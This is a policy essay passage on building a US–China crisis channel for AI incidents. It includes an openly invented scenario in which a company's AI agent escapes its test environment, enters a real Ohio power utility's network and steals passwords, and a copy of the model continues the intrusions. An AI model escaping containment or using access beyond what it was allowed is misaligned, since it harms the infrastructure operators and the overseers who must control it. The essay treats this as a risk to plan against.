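The chatbot error that nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship is even harder to classify, because no AI system attacked anyone and China suffered no damage. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* (2026) places the incident in the Middle East. To report it, Washington would have had to tell Beijing that it had almost stopped a Chinese ship by mistake. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complained that the technology world was too absorbed in imaginary disasters to pay attention to this real one. The channel's designers could make the same mistake if they prepare only for runaway agents, because bad chatbot advice can also send a warship towards the wrong target.

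### Three assessments

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche used the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. He argued that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one. According to EconoTimes' summary of his argument, one of them could therefore misread a technical event as an attack.

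He is right about the gap, but the Cold War example is less discouraging than it sounds. The governments that set up the 1963 hotline did not define an emergency, and the 1971 agreement let each side judge for itself whether an accident could lead to nuclear war. Vague criteria did less harm then because both governments knew what a nuclear explosion was and agreed that it was serious. The US and China don't share a sense of how serious it is to find an unknown party's AI agent in a power company's network. That depends on what the agent could have done and who sent it, which may take weeks to find out.

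Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology in *Before the first AI crisis*, put more weight on practice, arguing that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. They wrote when the summit seemed to have ended without a formal AI agreement, a few hours before the White House published its fact sheet. The institute has an interest in the subject because it has its own project to build a crisis communications system. But the nuclear risk reduction centres support the argument, since routine notices kept their staff in practice.

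Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust between the governments could hold this back. These exchanges would give the staff something to send when there is no incident. For example, they could share descriptions of how a runaway agent behaves on a network, which would help investigators recognise one without revealing how to build it.

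The rules LaRoche wants and the practice Kelly and colleagues want would each make the other easier to achieve. Officials who had handled ten minor incidents together would find it easier to agree on what "serious" means. If they wait for a definition before exchanging anything, they may still be discussing it when the first serious incident happens.

### A message sent during a confrontation

Suppose the channel is running but has only the rules the governments have announced, and American and Chinese warships are facing each other near Taiwan. All the details and times here are invented.

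At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday in Beijing, 8 p.m. on Monday in Washington, engineers at a private Chinese company find that one of their AI agents has escaped from a test. It was supposed to practise on a simulated power grid. Instead it got into the control network of a real electricity company in Ohio, where it stole passwords but switched nothing off. The engineers stop it. They are lucky to have noticed so soon, since OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.

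By hour 3, the company has told a ministry in Beijing. Officials there argue about whether an intrusion that broke nothing is serious enough to report. If they send a notice, they would be admitting during a military confrontation that Chinese software had been inside the American grid, and the Americans might never find out if Beijing kept quiet. Nobody wants to decide alone, so they refer it upwards, and approval takes another six hours.

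At hour 6 it is 2 a.m. in Washington. The electricity company on its own discovers the intrusion and calls the FBI, which soon traces the intrusion to China.

Beijing sends its message at hour 9. If it had sent the message four hours earlier, before any American had noticed the intrusion, the message would have been good evidence of innocence. Now it looks like an excuse made after being caught, although Beijing doesn't know that anyone has noticed.

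The message arrives at 5 a.m. in Washington. If the Treasury runs the American end of the channel, the person on duty may not know about the FBI's investigation or whom to wake. The message takes two hours to reach the president's advisers. They read that a Chinese company's agent entered an American network by accident and that the company has stopped it. Beijing has not included the stolen passwords or said which machines the agent reached, because it had no standard form to follow.

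The advisers are not sure they believe the message, and they worry that answering it would look like accepting the explanation. They are not required to acknowledge it, so they don't reply for three hours. It is now late evening in Beijing, and officials there cannot tell whether Washington has read the message, thinks it is a lie or is preparing to retaliate. Some of them want to put more forces on alert.

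At hour 14 Washington asks for the passwords. Two hours later, while officials in Beijing are trying to reach the company's engineers at 1 a.m., an electric utility in Pennsylvania reports an intrusion by the same model. Neither government knows that someone has downloaded an open-weight version and is running it on rented servers in a third country. Washington sees only that the attacks have continued after Beijing said the agent had stopped, so the obvious conclusion is that Beijing lied.

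The passwords arrive at hour 20. They match those the intruder stole in Ohio, but none were used in Pennsylvania, so investigators begin to treat the two intrusions as separate. The Americans have probably not struck anything by then, because the power is still on and they lose little by waiting. But for four hours they had good reason to believe that a true message was false. If the second intruder had cut the power to a city, those hours could have been very dangerous.

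Fairly simple rules would have prevented most of the trouble. If the governments had agreed to report any unauthorised entry into a power grid, the ministry might have sent the notice at hour 4, two hours before the electricity company detected anything. A standard form would have had a field for the passwords. A duty to acknowledge receipt within an hour, without having to accept the explanation, would have calmed Beijing. The form could also have stated that the notice covered only the company's own agent, so that an attack by another copy of the model would not make the notice look like a lie.

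### The case for a thin channel

Even the badly run exchange above was probably better than having no channel. Without one, officials in Beijing could still have used an embassy or a military line, but they would have had to choose between them during the crisis and explain why a software accident was worth a call. Xi's approval of the channel also gives a cautious official some protection if he recommends telling the Americans. Wang Zichen, an analyst at the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the improvement in relations last longer than personal diplomacy between two leaders.

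An early agreement may also encourage other countries to set up similar channels. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, said after the New York talks that the mechanism set a precedent they might follow. A channel would be especially valuable for India and Pakistan, which have far less time than the US and China to correct a mistake.

However, a weak channel can give false comfort. Politicians may cite it as proof that they have dealt with the problem, and put off the harder work of making companies look for incidents. A deceitful government could also use it to send a false explanation, although it could do that through an embassy too. False comfort seems the more serious risk, because Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of weakening America's lead.

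Suppose that a company discovers a dangerous incident in time in half of all cases, that a message about it reaches the right people in time in half of those, and that they believe it in half of those. A thin channel would then correct one in eight dangerous misunderstandings. These numbers are only illustrative, but one in eight would be a good return on a few desks and a secure line. Perfect staffing and forms would raise the share only to one in four, because the company would still miss half the incidents and the receivers would still doubt half the messages.

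The two governments could begin by sending a test message every day. The operators of the Moscow hotline send test messages around the clock. The governments could do this before agreeing on what an incident is, or even on what to call the technology.
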